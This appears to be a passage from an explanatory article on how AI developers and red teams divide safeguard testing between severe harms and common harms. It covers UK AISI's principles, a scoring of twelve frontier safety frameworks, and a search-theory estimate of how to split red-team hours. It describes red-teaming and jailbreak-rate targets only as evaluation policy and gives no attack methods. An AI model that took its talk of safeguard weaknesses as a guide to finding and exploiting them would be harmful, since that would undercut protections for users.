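Under UK AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards, also from 2025, the developer first states which misusers and kinds of misuse the safeguards must withstand. The developer then collects evidence, plans further checks after release and argues that the evidence is sufficient. Readers can check coverage more easily because they can compare the tests with the stated requirements. But the developer writes the requirements, so narrow ones could be easy to satisfy.

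None of the three documents explains how to divide a fixed number of hours among harm categories, which is understandable because the right division depends on the product and its users. But a developer could follow the guidance on severe risks closely and spend almost no time on common ones.

### How far safety frameworks rank risks

Large developers also publish safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

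The frameworks scored between 0% and 75% on how clearly they rank risks by likelihood and severity. Cohere scored highest on this criterion, despite having the lowest overall score. It rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues could not see how this connected to specific harm scenarios. No company published probability and severity scores for such scenarios.

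Nine of the 12 companies track two to four areas of risk, usually including weapons and cyberattacks, and most don't explain why they chose those areas over others. Almost none commits to searching for new kinds of risk, and all 12 scored 10% or less on that criterion. Such a search could reveal a category missing from the grid.

The frameworks also rarely state how good safeguards have to be. No company set a measurable requirement such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without one, a red team can't easily tell when it has done enough testing in a category.

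These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. A developer may run open-ended tests without promising them in its framework, or promise tests it doesn't run. The assessment is also partly out of date, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write one of the 12 frameworks, for the technology company G42.

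### The case for putting severe harms first

Many of these frameworks prioritize the most severe harms. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as whether it is severe and whether its effects would be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

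The main argument for this policy is that society can't learn from a catastrophe the way it learns from smaller failures. A provider that discovers scam letters can still limit the losses, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, fixing the model the next day is too late.

Critics say the policy leaves common harms to ordinary users under-tested. The sexualised images that people made with Grok support this criticism, because a short test could have revealed the problem. In 2024, Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues made the related argument that the focus on AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction had drawn attention away from existing military uses of AI, including surveillance and targeting.

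Requiring harm to be immediate or irreversible can also exclude damage that builds up over time. A million frauds of $1,000 each cost $1 billion, even if no single case looks catastrophic. A company can still choose to include such harm, as Meta's framework does by listing widespread economic damage from scams among the catastrophic outcomes to prevent.

Developers also test for common harms. OpenAI tested how Astra, acting as an agent, handles requests to commit fraud, and ran separate tests for users under 18 on topics such as eating disorders and sexual content. Many of those tests concern the model's effect on a vulnerable user rather than misuse.

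A red team can test for common harms without taking much time from severe ones. Suppose a team has 20 hours, a weakness in biological safeguards takes five hours to find on average, and a weakness in each of four common categories takes ten minutes. By the formula from search theory, the team has a 98% chance of finding the biological weakness if it spends all 20 hours looking for it. If the team instead spends 16 hours on biology and one hour on each common category, that chance falls to 96%, and the team almost certainly finds the other four weaknesses.

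The move is worthwhile unless the harm at stake in biology is more than about 180 times the harm in each common category, which it could be for a potential epidemic. The example assumes that each category has one weakness and that everything the team finds gets fixed, so it is of little use for a category with hundreds of separate weaknesses.

If a weakness takes only ten minutes to find, though, the developer probably knows about it already. Critics who call for more red-teaming may then be right that people have too little protection from common harms, but more red-teaming might not solve that problem. Designing a fix that stops fraud without refusing the many honest users who make almost identical requests would be harder than finding the weakness.
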